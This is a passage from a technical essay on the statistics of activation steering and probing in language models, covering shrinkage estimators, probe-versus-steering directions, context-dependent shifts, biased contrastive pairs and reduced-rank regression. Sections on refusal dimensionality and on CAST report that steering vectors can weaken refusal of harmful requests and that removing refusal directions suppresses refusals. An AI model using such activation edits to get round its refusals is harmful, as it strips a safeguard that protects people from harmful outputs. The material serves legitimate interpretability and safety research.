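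In practice, the developer doesn't know where the signal is. Bayesian regression has the same problem, and *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (Aguilar and Bürkner, 2025) describes the usual compromise, in which one global scale shrinks every coefficient and a local scale for each coefficient allows large ones to shrink less. The paper also models correlations between the coefficients. This improved the estimates when predictors were strongly correlated but improved predictions only modestly, so extra structure is not always worth adding. Low-rank maps can be treated similarly, by shrinking each singular value by its own amount.

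### The discriminant and its covariance matrix

The within-class covariance, Σ_W, describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. It matters most for probes, which are directions w used to read a concept from an activation h through the score w·h. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

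Let Δμ be the difference between the two class means. The mean difference is one possible probe, but it ignores Σ_W. Fisher's linear discriminant,

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ,

takes it into account. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

A two-dimensional example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate but not in the second. Both coordinates have within-class variance 1, and their within-class correlation is 0.8. Scoring along the mean difference, (1, 0), gives an AUROC of 0.76. Scoring along the discriminant, which is proportional to (1, −0.8), gives 0.88. The second coordinate contains no information about the class on its own, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting part of it removes some of the noise from the score.

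The difficulty is estimating Σ_W, which has 8,390,656 distinct entries when d = 4,096. With N labelled examples, the sample covariance has rank at most N − 2, because computing the two class means uses up two degrees of freedom. With 1,000 examples, the estimate has no within-class variation in at least 3,098 directions, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero in those directions.

Having more examples than dimensions makes the sample covariance invertible, but it doesn't make the inverse accurate. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, consider a case with d = 3,072 and 20,000 examples. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance would range from about 0.37 to 1.94. Inverting it would give the most weight to directions whose variance was underestimated.

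The Ledoit–Wolf estimate deals with this by shrinking the sample covariance S toward a matrix with equal variances:

(1 − a)S + aτI, where τ = tr(S)/d.

Here τ is the average variance per direction and I is the identity matrix. The weight a is the estimated sampling variance of S divided by the squared distance between S and τI, capped at 1. This weight minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, a slightly different goal from finding the best probe. Jing and colleagues' weight for a related vector uses the same ratio of noise to observed gap.

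Inverting the shrunken matrix gives a direction from the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

with λ = aτ/(1 − a). In a direction with within-class variance e, this formula multiplies the mean difference by 1/(e + λ). At λ = τ, a direction with 99 times the average variance gets a hundredth of the weight of a direction with no variance. At λ = 100τ, it gets about half, and as λ grows further the weights become equal and w_λ becomes the mean difference. With a small λ and plenty of data, w_λ approaches the discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions, it approaches something else, namely the part of Δμ that lies where the sample happens to show no within-class variation.

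### How much shrinkage helps probes

Lee and colleagues tested how much the covariance helps detect hallucinations, using three datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 examples. Averaged over three models and the three datasets, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.834 and the Ledoit–Wolf discriminant 0.920. The best linear probe, logistic regression with a ridge penalty that shrinks the weights toward zero, reached 0.952. The Ledoit–Wolf discriminant thus closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the logistic regression lowered its AUROC to 0.790, because the rescaling inflates directions whose variance is small and badly estimated.

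Lee and colleagues concluded that complicated probes seem necessary mostly because covariances are hard to estimate. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with far more data, between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples per model. At that scale, the Ledoit–Wolf weight fell below 0.0001 and shrinkage changed almost nothing. Going from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples did raise the discriminant's AUROC, from 0.557 to 0.610 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.599 to 0.632 in Qwen2.5 3B. But a small neural network still beat the discriminant by 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models, so covariance error could not be the whole explanation.

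The disagreement may come from the task. Bhandari and colleagues add the word "True" or "False" to a model's answer, and the probe has to detect whether that word correctly labels the answer. The right output depends on the combination of the word and the answer's correctness, which is hard for any linear score to capture, and they acknowledge that the network may be computing this combination. Their result better supports the narrower claim that a probe needs less shrinkage as N/d grows.

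Validation can also set the amount of shrinkage. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a ridge logistic probe and picks the penalty with the highest accuracy on held-out examples. The probe's accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6% across six models and six datasets, about 4.0 percentage points above the mean difference and 3.1 above the same probe with a fixed penalty.

Gao and colleagues also measured stability by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the examples, refitting the probe and comparing the directions. The median cosine was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. On average, the mean difference was more stable than the probe with either penalty. Like Braun's, these cosines overstate accuracy because the samples overlap. A mean difference whose cosine with μ was 0.71 would score about 0.89 on this test.

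RAPTOR's near-perfect steering results are weak evidence about behaviour, because Gao and colleagues choose each steering strength so that the probe's own probability reaches an extreme target, and then count how often it reaches that target. They also had a language model judge open-ended text about films, and RAPTOR's vectors controlled sentiment better than those of one rival method. They did not test the mean difference in that comparison.

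### The best probe is not the best steering vector

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested the whole family w_λ for both probing and steering. It used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and two concepts, truthfulness (from TruthfulQA) and sentiment (from Yelp reviews). For each model and concept, it computed the mean difference and 13 directions with λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ.

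They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. They scored it as a steering vector by adding it to the activations and measuring the change in the model's preference. For truthfulness, the preference was the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

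To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect of steering fixed. They measured this side effect as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and set each direction's strength so that the change matched what the mean difference caused at one modest strength.

| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect of a chosen w_λ relative to the mean difference | The same with matched texts |
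|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

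Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, and the separation also appeared in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction, so there was little steering to optimise.

It is less certain whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference. For truthfulness, no gain reached the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. For sentiment, a λ chosen on one half of the held-out reviews produced 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference on the other half. However, they had computed those directions from the first 120 words of each review, and steered on prompts made of the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts too, the gain disappeared in Llama and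 Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma is also less impressive than it looks, because the matched texts cut the mean difference's own effect to about a third.

The measure of side effects covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so two directions held to the same limit on this measure could still damage long answers or arithmetic by different amounts. For a third concept, whether a model can answer a question, the probe direction steered almost as well as the mean difference in two of the three models. A probe can therefore sometimes be reused for steering, but this needs to be tested.

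### A statistical and a causal explanation

There are two reasons why the best steering direction might lie where it does, and they make different predictions about more data.

The causal reason would apply even with unlimited examples. In the two-dimensional example, the discriminant (1, −0.8) works well for reading the concept because it cancels shared noise. Adding it to an activation doesn't cancel any noise, and it shifts the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. Only 78% of the discriminant's length lies along the mean difference.

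Sadeghi and Becker checked a simple version of this account, in which only the part of the push along Δμ affects behaviour. The predicted effect of w_λ is its cosine with Δμ, multiplied by how much harder the budget allows it to push. Near the probe end, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46 and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, so the effect should be weak. The prediction correctly located the best steering region in all six cases, but it underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment. At λ = 100τ in Qwen, it predicted 1.19 times the effect of the mean difference, but the measured ratio was 1.51. Some part of the push outside the estimated Δμ must therefore also affect behaviour.

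Sampling error offers a statistical reason for that. The estimated Δμ is noisiest in the directions where activations vary most, and w_λ shrinks exactly those directions. Suppose the true mean difference is spread evenly, on average, over all directions. The coordinate-by-coordinate formula then gives factors proportional to 1/(e + λ), with

λ = (n/R)τ,

for n pairs of independent texts. So the same family that regularises a probe also contains the best shrunken estimate of the mean difference, at a different λ.

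Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from 2,944 answers and 1,000 reviews, or roughly 1,470 and 500 pairs. If R were 20, the best λ would be about 74τ for truthfulness and 25τ for sentiment, both within the range where steering worked best. This agreement could be luck, because the value of 20 comes from multiple-choice pairs on other behaviours, and R is probably higher for unmatched reviews. Sampling error also cannot explain why the sentiment gain mostly vanished with matched texts. That suggests the original vectors, which came from a different kind of text, were biased, and more reviews of the same length would not have removed the bias.

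If sampling error contributes, the best λ for probing and the best λ for steering should move apart as the sample size n grows. The best λ for a probe should fall because its covariance needs less shrinkage. The best λ for steering should rise in proportion to n, and any advantage over the plain mean difference should fade, whereas an advantage with a causal origin would remain. Sadeghi and Becker estimated each family from a single sample size, so their results cannot distinguish sampling error from a causal effect. Recomputing the directions from 100, 300 and 1,000 reviews and steering with each set would distinguish them.

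## Errors that more pairs do not remove

Even if unlimited pairs made the mean difference exactly equal to μ, steering with it could still fail. The right direction or size of the push may depend on the prompt, in which case one fixed vector is too simple and a more flexible intervention is needed. The positive and negative texts may also differ in something besides the behaviour, such as topic or length, so that μ partly reflects that difference. Fixing this requires better pairs or a correction to the vector.

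### One vector for two contexts

Suppose a behaviour comes up in two equally common contexts. In one, the shift that produces it is u₁, a vector of length one. In the other it is u₂, also of length one and at right angles to u₁. The mean difference converges to

μ = (u₁ + u₂)/2,

which has a length of 0.71 and a cosine of 0.71 with each correct direction. At strength 1, it supplies half of the push that each context needs. Strength 2 supplies all of it but adds an equally strong push in the direction meant for the other context. No strength brings the squared error below 0.5, which is half the squared length of the correct shift.

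Convergence does not reveal this error. Two differences from the same context have a cosine of 1 and two from different contexts have a cosine of 0, so ρ is about 0.5 and R is about 1. With twenty pairs, the mean difference then has a cosine of about 0.98 with μ, even though μ is not the correct direction for either context. The loss is smaller when the correct directions are closer together. If they are 60° apart, their average has a cosine of 0.87 with each. The loss grows with the number of contexts, and with five mutually perpendicular directions the cosine falls to 0.45.

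An intervention that reads the context can avoid the error. Suppose the activation contains a number s that equals 1 in one context and −1 in the other. The correct shift is then

(u₁ + u₂)/2 + s(u₁ − u₂)/2,

a constant plus a rank-1 map. It has about three times as many numbers to estimate as a steering vector does.

In *Steering Clear*, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024) studied this trade-off in a toy classification task. They made steering harder by packing more features into the activation space, steering more attributes at once, or giving the steered attribute more possible values. Steering vectors did worse as the task became more complex, while more flexible interventions did worse only when data was scarce. With little data, steering vectors usually outperformed the more flexible interventions at every level of complexity.

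The number of values an attribute can take could affect how well a fixed vector steers it. Suppose the attribute is colour, the colours have directions perpendicular to each other, and steering has to turn every input red. A blue input needs the shift "red minus blue" and a green one needs "red minus green", and these two shifts have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. A fixed vector is exact if there is only one other colour, but with nine others the average shift has a cosine of only 0.75 with each correct shift.

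*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* also uses a toy classification task and shows a case where no fixed vector is enough. Its alternative, LoReSt, adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. LoReSt did better than a fixed vector when the activation space was constrained or the task needed a more complex transformation, but it used data less efficiently on easy tasks. Neither paper tested language models, and both toy settings contain only categorical attributes.

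In language models, the same vector often has opposite effects on different prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how each question's logit gap changed with steering strength. In many of the datasets where steering worked poorly, the gap moved the wrong way for almost half of the questions. Braun found the same for about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because Tan and colleagues trained on about 400 pairs per dataset. At R = 20, a vector trained on that many pairs has a cosine of 0.98 with μ.

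Some of the variation was related to the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced A against B and Yes against No in their training pairs, but some vectors worked much better when the target answer was, for example, Yes. Balancing the pairs keeps the answer token out of the averaged vector, but prompts can still respond differently to that vector. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may be hard to steer because they are actually several behaviours, though they also mention small or poor datasets as a possible cause.

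### Concept granularity

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a concept's direction rotates from one question to another. ("Rank-1 steering" here means adding one fixed vector.) They studied 20 concepts, including humour, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer.

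Let γ be the average cosine between two differences that share a question, and A the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Concept granularity is the ratio

G = γ/A,

averaged over layers. A high value means that different prompts agree on the direction for any one question but that this direction changes between questions. The measured values ran from 0.73 to 1.30.

Values below 1 are possible because two differences with the same question always come from different prompts, whereas about a fifth of all pairs share a prompt. If the noise splits into the template, question and remainder parts used earlier, with every difference rescaled to length one, then

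G ≈ (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ_Q))/(‖μ‖² + tr(Σ_T)/5).

Disagreement between prompts therefore lowers G and can hide real rotation between questions.

Robertson and colleagues graded each steered model from 0 to 100 on expressing the concept and on coherence, and averaged the two grades to get its utility. Over the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best utility found and 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of that utility (0.37 by rank correlation). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each. Calculated from their tables, the correlation with utility is −0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.46 in Llama, but only −0.17 in Gemma 3 27B.

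Their largest practical gain uses A alone. They computed A at the last token of the prompt and searched over layers and strengths in only the 15 layers where A was highest. This cut the average number of trials by 39.8%, from 13.7 to 8.2, and changed the best utility by 0.16 points on average. However, it noticeably lowered the best utility in 8 of the 60 combinations, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

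GRACE, the workflow that Robertson and colleagues build from these statistics, looks for three faults that a developer can fix before steering:

- If a few very long differences dominate the mean, rescale every difference to length one. In Gemma 3 27B this helped 12 of the 20 concepts, by up to 6.5 points.
- If some prompt pairs disagree with the rest, average only the largest group that agrees. A small pilot test selected this remedy in 6 of the 60 cases, and the largest gain was 3.2 points.
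- If A peaks at different layers for the prompt and for the generated reply, search the best layers of both. This halved the number of cases that the restricted search had harmed by more than one point, from eight to four.

GRACE doesn't try to lower granularity itself. It uses granularity to predict how much difficulty will remain after these repairs.

### Whether one good direction exists

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists and that the main obstacle is the effort needed to find it. Their results for Gemma 3 27B support this. The best vector reached a utility above 80 for 17 of the 20 concepts. It reached 87.6 for the concept with the highest granularity, a habit of citing books and news outlets.

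Gemma 2 2B, the smaller Gemma model, fits the claim less well. Its best vectors scored only 55.3 for malice and 57.2 for self-deprecation, while a perfectly coherent reply that ignores the concept scores 50. Three searches of 50 trials each had failed to find a good vector for these concepts. The negative correlation with best utility also suggests a limit on what one vector can do, because if the search only needed more trials, the best result would come later but would not be lower.

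Robertson and colleagues' own analysis of variance further complicates the claim. Questions accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, prompts for 16%, and combinations of the two for the rest. Because each question had only five prompts, the 42% includes some of the remaining noise, and correcting for this lowers the questions' share to about 30%. They conclude that "a single vector cannot represent a subspace".

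The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Replies to a cooking question and a tax question produce different activations partly because they discuss different things, so the activation differences can change direction between questions even if the same vector would change the behaviour in both. Robertson and colleagues tried three other ways to build a vector, on eight concepts, and none improved utility by more than 0.1 points on average. But they didn't compare a single vector with an intervention that adapts to the question, which would test the claim directly.

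Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, varied the number of directions from one to five. They used 200 pairs for each of two kinds of refusal, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One direction was enough to both cause and suppress the refusals that safety training produces, and more directions added little. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to refuse harmless requests.

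Their two tests provide different evidence about whether a fixed vector is too simple. To cause refusal, they added a weighted sum of the directions, with the same weights for every prompt. That sum is still one fixed vector, so extra directions only widened the choice of vectors. To suppress refusal, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the directions, so the edit depended on the prompt. This edit failed with five directions, perhaps because general refusal needs more of them, or because methods for finding directions of high variation pick the wrong ones. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also began to make the text incoherent.

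Whether one direction is enough therefore depends on the behaviour, the context and the model. A developer with few pairs can reasonably try a single direction first. If it fails, high granularity is a reason to test alternatives.

### Pairs that differ in something else

If the positive and negative texts differ systematically in something besides the behaviour, like the answer letter in the sycophancy example, adding more pairs does not remove that difference from the mean difference. When the unwanted part is perpendicular to the wanted part, the cosine between the mean difference and the right direction converges to 0.89 if the unwanted part is half as long as the wanted part, and to 0.71 if they are equally long.

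In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show that such a vector can do well on the wrong test. They gave Llama 3.2 1B logic problems whose correct label was either "entailment" or "contradiction", and the model always answered "entailment". Their vector was the difference between the average activations on problems the model got right and on problems it got wrong. Because the model was right only when the correct label was "entailment", the vector captured the label.

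Adding the vector raised accuracy to 100% on the kinds of problem that the model had failed, but lowered it from 99.6% to 40.4% on kinds that the model already handled, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. More problems of the same kind would not have helped, because the label would still have been correlated with whether the model succeeded. The useful test was to steer on problems where better reasoning and a preference for one label lead to different answers.

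Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove unwanted differences without having to name them. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, needs examples of several concepts. It starts from δ, the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' means. For each concept c it then computes the scatter matrix

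S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

where Σ_c is the covariance within that concept and δ_c is the concept's own displacement from the average. The method subtracts r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter. It takes the k leading eigenvectors of the result and keeps only the part of δ that lies in their span.

Suppose r = 1. Along a topic direction, the target has a scatter of 4 and the other concepts have an average scatter of 5. The difference is −1, so the method tends to discard that direction. If another direction has a scatter of 2 for the target and an average of 0.5 for the others, the difference is 1.5 and the method is likely to keep it.

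Xenos and colleagues planted a topic bias in the data for ten concepts. They built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The uncorrected vector scored 0.565 with the natural set and 0.306 with the skewed one, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both sets were the same size, so the drop came from the mix of topics and not from a shortage of examples. The uncorrected vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so at most 53% of its length could lie along any direction perpendicular to the topic. The corrected vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. Removing the known topic direction outright gave a score of 0.583.

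The correction works only if the other concepts also vary along the unwanted direction. If every example of the target were a numbered list and no other example were, the method would keep the list format as part of the concept. Estimating the scatter matrices also adds error, and Xenos and colleagues warn that the matrices become unreliable with very few examples. The method reduces bias but increases variance, and their tests do not show how many examples are needed to make that tradeoff worthwhile.

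### A safety cost that can be removed

Steering vectors for apparently harmless traits can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for a part of the vector that causes this damage but contributes little to the intended effect. They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness against seven attack scenarios.

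Their method, CAST, learns a direction r̂ of length one and subtracts the vector's component along it:

v* = v − r̂(r̂·v).

It chooses r̂ to restore refusals of harmful prompts, under two constraints. The model's output on prompts about the target trait must stay close to what the original vector produces, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

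| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original change in behaviour, depending on the model. They also resisted three types of attack not included in training. On borderline but harmless requests, the rate of false refusals was at most 3.2 percentage points above that of the unsteered model.

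These results show that the steering effect did not depend on making the models less safe. It is less clear that CAST isolates a harmful component. In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the edited vector than with no steering, so the edit must have added some resistance as well as removing a defect. The training objective rewards added resistance. Subtracting a component along a freely chosen direction can also turn v to point anywhere less than 90° from its original direction. CAST therefore has about as much freedom as training a new steering vector, and it needs enough prompts to train one well.

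Li and Kasneci did not vary the number of pairs, so the loss of safety may also come partly from sampling error, which more pairs would reduce.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve, which plots error against the number of pairs, can separate bias from variance. If the pairs are independent, the squared distance from the shift that the behaviour really needs follows

E(n) = B + V/n,

where B is the squared bias and V/n the variance. On a plot of error against 1/n, this is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at B. Two sample sizes are enough for a rough estimate, B ≈ 2E(2n) − E(n). If the error is 1.00 with 40 pairs and 0.75 with 80, the curve should level off at about 0.50. A third size is a useful check: with 160 pairs, the error should be about 0.63.

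In practice, nobody knows the shift the behaviour needs, so the developer has to plot failures on held-out prompts against the number of pairs. The failures may not follow the formula exactly, but a flat curve still means that more pairs of the same kind will bring little improvement.

Plotting the distance to a vector from a larger sample of the same pairs would not reveal a bias that both vectors share, because the distance falls toward zero as pairs are added regardless of the bias. In Braun's data, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most datasets when the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and stopped before the answer. Yet these vectors did not steer clearly better than those from prompt styles that converged more slowly.

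A plateau on held-out prompts has several possible causes, which look the same on the curve.

| Cause of the plateau | Change that should lower it |
|---|---|
| One fixed vector is too simple | An intervention that depends on the activation |
| The two texts in each pair differ in something else | Pairs that balance or reverse that difference |
| All pairs share a few templates | More templates |
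| The layer or strength is wrong | A new search over both |
| The score is already at its maximum | A harder test |

A plateau caused by shared templates is easy to mistake for bias, but it is sampling error that extra questions cannot reduce.

To test whether a single vector is too simple, the developer can sort the pairs by context and build a separate vector for each. In the example with two perpendicular directions, separate vectors would remove the error. If both contexts share the same misleading difference, such as positive answers being longer than negative ones, each vector will contain it and the plateau will remain. Splitting the pairs in half doubles the variance of each vector, so this comparison works best once the curve has flattened.

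## Fitting a low-rank map by reduced-rank regression

Contrastive pairs already provide the data for fitting an intervention that depends on the activation. Each pair gives an activation x without the behaviour and an activation y with it, so a developer can fit the linear function of x that best predicts y. This is ordinary regression with a vector of d numbers as the output. Limiting the rank of the coefficient matrix makes it reduced-rank regression.

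The rank limit should apply to the change, y − x, rather than to y itself. A rank-8 map from x to y would leave only eight numbers' worth of information about the prompt in the activation, and the model would lose most of what it had computed. A rank-8 map from x to the difference δ = y − x leaves the rest of the activation alone. The steered activation is then

h + v̂ + Bᵀ(h − x̄),

where x̄ is the average activation without the behaviour, v̂ is the mean difference and B is a d × d matrix of rank at most r. If h = x̄, the map does exactly what the steering vector does. At rank 0 it is the steering vector for every prompt.

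### The algorithm

Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal Selection of Reduced Rank Estimators of High-Dimensional Matrices*, trace the method to Anderson in 1951 and its name to Izenman in 1975. Applied to contrastive pairs, it has four steps:

1. Centre the data. Subtract x̄ from every activation without the behaviour and v̂ from every difference, and stack the results as the rows of two n × d matrices, X and Δ.
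2. Fit least squares. The coefficients are B̂ = X⁺Δ, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. If XᵀX is invertible, this is the familiar (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΔ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the fitted values XB̂. It splits them into a sum of terms sⱼuⱼwⱼᵀ, with the largest sⱼ first. Each wⱼ is a direction in which the map pushes, and sⱼ² is the total squared size of that push over all the examples.
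4. Keep the first r directions. If W has the columns w₁ to wᵣ, the final coefficients are B̂WWᵀ.

Although the rank limit isn't a convex constraint, the problem has an exact solution in closed form, as *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* (2012) points out. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. The least-squares residual is perpendicular to anything that a linear function of X can produce, so for every candidate B

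‖Δ − XB‖² = ‖Δ − XB̂‖² + ‖XB̂ − XB‖².

The first term doesn't depend on B, so we only need to minimise the second. This means finding the best rank-r approximation to the fitted values, which a truncated singular value decomposition provides.

Truncating B̂ itself would generally give a different and worse map. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, show why with a two-dimensional example. The first input has a coefficient vector twice as long as the second input's, but the second input has nine times the variance. The first accounts for 2² × 1 = 4 units of output variance and the second for 1² × 9 = 9. Reduced-rank regression therefore keeps the second input, whereas truncating the coefficients keeps the first because its coefficient vector is longer. The two methods agree when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but activations do not vary this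 way.

### What each rank costs

Suppose the centred differences follow Δ = XB* + E, where B* is the true coefficient matrix and the entries of E are independent normal noise with variance σ². Let q be the rank of X and let sⱼ now denote the singular values of the true signal XB*. Bunea and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the fitted changes, summed over all examples and coordinates, is at most a constant times

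(sum of sⱼ² for j > r) + σ²r(d + q).

The first term is the approximation error from the directions that the rank limit discards. The second is the estimation error, roughly σ² times the number of free parameters. A rank-r map has r(d + q − r) of these rather than r(2d − r), because only q independent directions of X affect the fit. According to *Joint Variable and Rank Selection for Parsimonious Estimation of High-Dimensional Matrices* (Bunea, She and Wegkamp, 2012), no method can improve on the order r(d + q) in general, under suitable conditions on X.

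With d = 4,096 and n = 100, centring uses one degree of freedom, so q = 99. The mean shift v̂ has an error of dσ²/n, or about 41σ² per example. Each extra rank adds about (4,096 + 99)σ²/100, or 42σ², to the error, up to constants. An unrestricted map adds dqσ²/n, or 4,055σ².

| n | Mean shift | Each added rank | Unrestricted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41σ² | 42σ² | 4,055σ² |
| 500 | 8.2σ² | 9.2σ² | 4,088σ² |
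| 1,000 | 4.1σ² | 5.1σ² | 4,092σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.41σ² | 0.82σ² | 1,678σ² |

Of the 42σ² error for one rank at n = 100, about 41σ² comes from estimating the direction of the push and about 1σ² from estimating how its size depends on the activation. Adding a rank therefore adds about as much error as estimating a second steering vector. If the developer already has a good direction and wants only to learn when to push harder along it, the error on these prompts is about forty times lower.

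Suppose the true map has four directions, and the average squared sizes of their pushes per example are 120σ², 60σ², 20σ² and 5σ². If we use the parameter count for the variance and leave out the mean shift, the expected error per example is as follows.

| Rank | Discarded signal | Total error, n = 100 | Total error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205σ² | 205σ² | 205σ² |
| 1 | 85σ² | 127σ² | 90σ² |
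| 2 | 25σ² | 109σ² | 35σ² |
| 3 | 5σ² | 131σ² | 20.3σ² |
| 4 | 0 | 168σ² | 20.4σ² |

With 100 pairs, the best map has rank 2, although the true map has rank 4. With 1,000 pairs, a third direction becomes worth including, but a fourth makes almost no difference.

These figures are approximations, and the guarantee behind them is much looser. The explicit version of the theorem holds for any θ > 0 and bounds the error by

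(1 + 2/θ)² (sum of sⱼ² for j > r) + 2(1 + θ)(1 + 2/θ) r e²,

where e is the largest singular value of the noise after projection onto the columns of X. The factor on the noise is smallest at θ = √2, where it equals about 11.7, and the factor on the discarded signal is then 5.8. The expected value of e is at most σ(√d + √q), whose square is 5,469σ² in the example. (One corollary prints the smaller quantity d + q, which is 4,195 here, but its proof only supports the larger one.) The guaranteed cost per rank thus comes to about 640σ² per example, 15 times the figure in the table. By rank 7 the guarantee is weaker than the exact 4,055σ² for a map with no rank limit at all.

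The theorem therefore shows how error grows with r, d and q, but it isn't useful for deciding how many pairs to collect. The actual error from adding a direction should be much closer to 42σ². Even if the direction contained no signal and the fit picked up the strongest noise instead, the added error would be about 55σ².

### When examples are fewer than coordinates

The unrestricted map does not improve between 100 and 1,000 examples. When n is at most d, least squares can fit every difference exactly, including the noise. The combined error of the map and the mean shift is then 4,096σ² per example, regardless of n, which equals the total noise in one difference. The residuals are all zero, so they can't be used to check whether the map is right or to estimate σ². Bunea and colleagues leave estimating σ² in this case to future research.

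When the fit is exact, the fitted values equal the observed differences, so step 3 also changes: it decomposes the differences themselves. The r directions are then the leading principal components of the differences, and X does not affect which ones the method picks. So a direction in which the pairs differ for random reasons can outrank one in which the difference depends reliably on the prompt.

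A second problem arises with new prompts, because the 100 centred activations span only 99 directions and don't determine how the shift should change along the other 3,997. Adding any matrix that acts only on those 3,997 directions leaves the fit unchanged, so 3,997 × 4,096 coefficients, about 16.4 million, are undetermined. The pseudo-inverse sets them to zero. If the map outputs δ, the part of a new activation outside the span therefore has no effect on the shift. If it outputs y, the map erases that part, even without a rank limit.

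The error bound measures error only on the prompts in the sample, so it doesn't cover this problem. Bunea and colleagues extend it to the coefficients only if XᵀX is invertible, which is impossible with fewer examples than coordinates. Limiting the rank doesn't help, because it restricts how many directions in activation space the map uses but not which ones.

How much this matters depends on where new activations lie. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the span of 100 examples would contain 2.4% of a new activation's squared distance from the mean. If most of the variation lay in 50 directions, the span could contain nearly all of it. The developer can measure this share on unlabelled prompts. A low share would mean the map mostly applies the mean difference.

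An experiment in *Steering Awareness* (2025) suggests that the span of a small training set can be enough. The paper fitted a full affine map by least squares to 140 pairs, each consisting of a concept's steering vector and the resulting change in the activation at layer 41. On held-out concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Using a rescaled steering vector as the prediction gave 0.44, and predicting the same change for every concept gave 0.31. Since there were far fewer pairs than coordinates, the held-out vectors probably lay largely within the span of the training vectors. But steering vectors for named concepts may be more alike than activations from real conversations, so the result doesn't show that 140 pairs would be enough for an intervention.

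### Adding a ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖B‖² to the squared error. If the squares of the examples' components along some input direction sum to s², ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficients for that direction by s²/(s² + λ). It shrinks the coefficients most in directions where the examples vary least, which is where least squares is least reliable.

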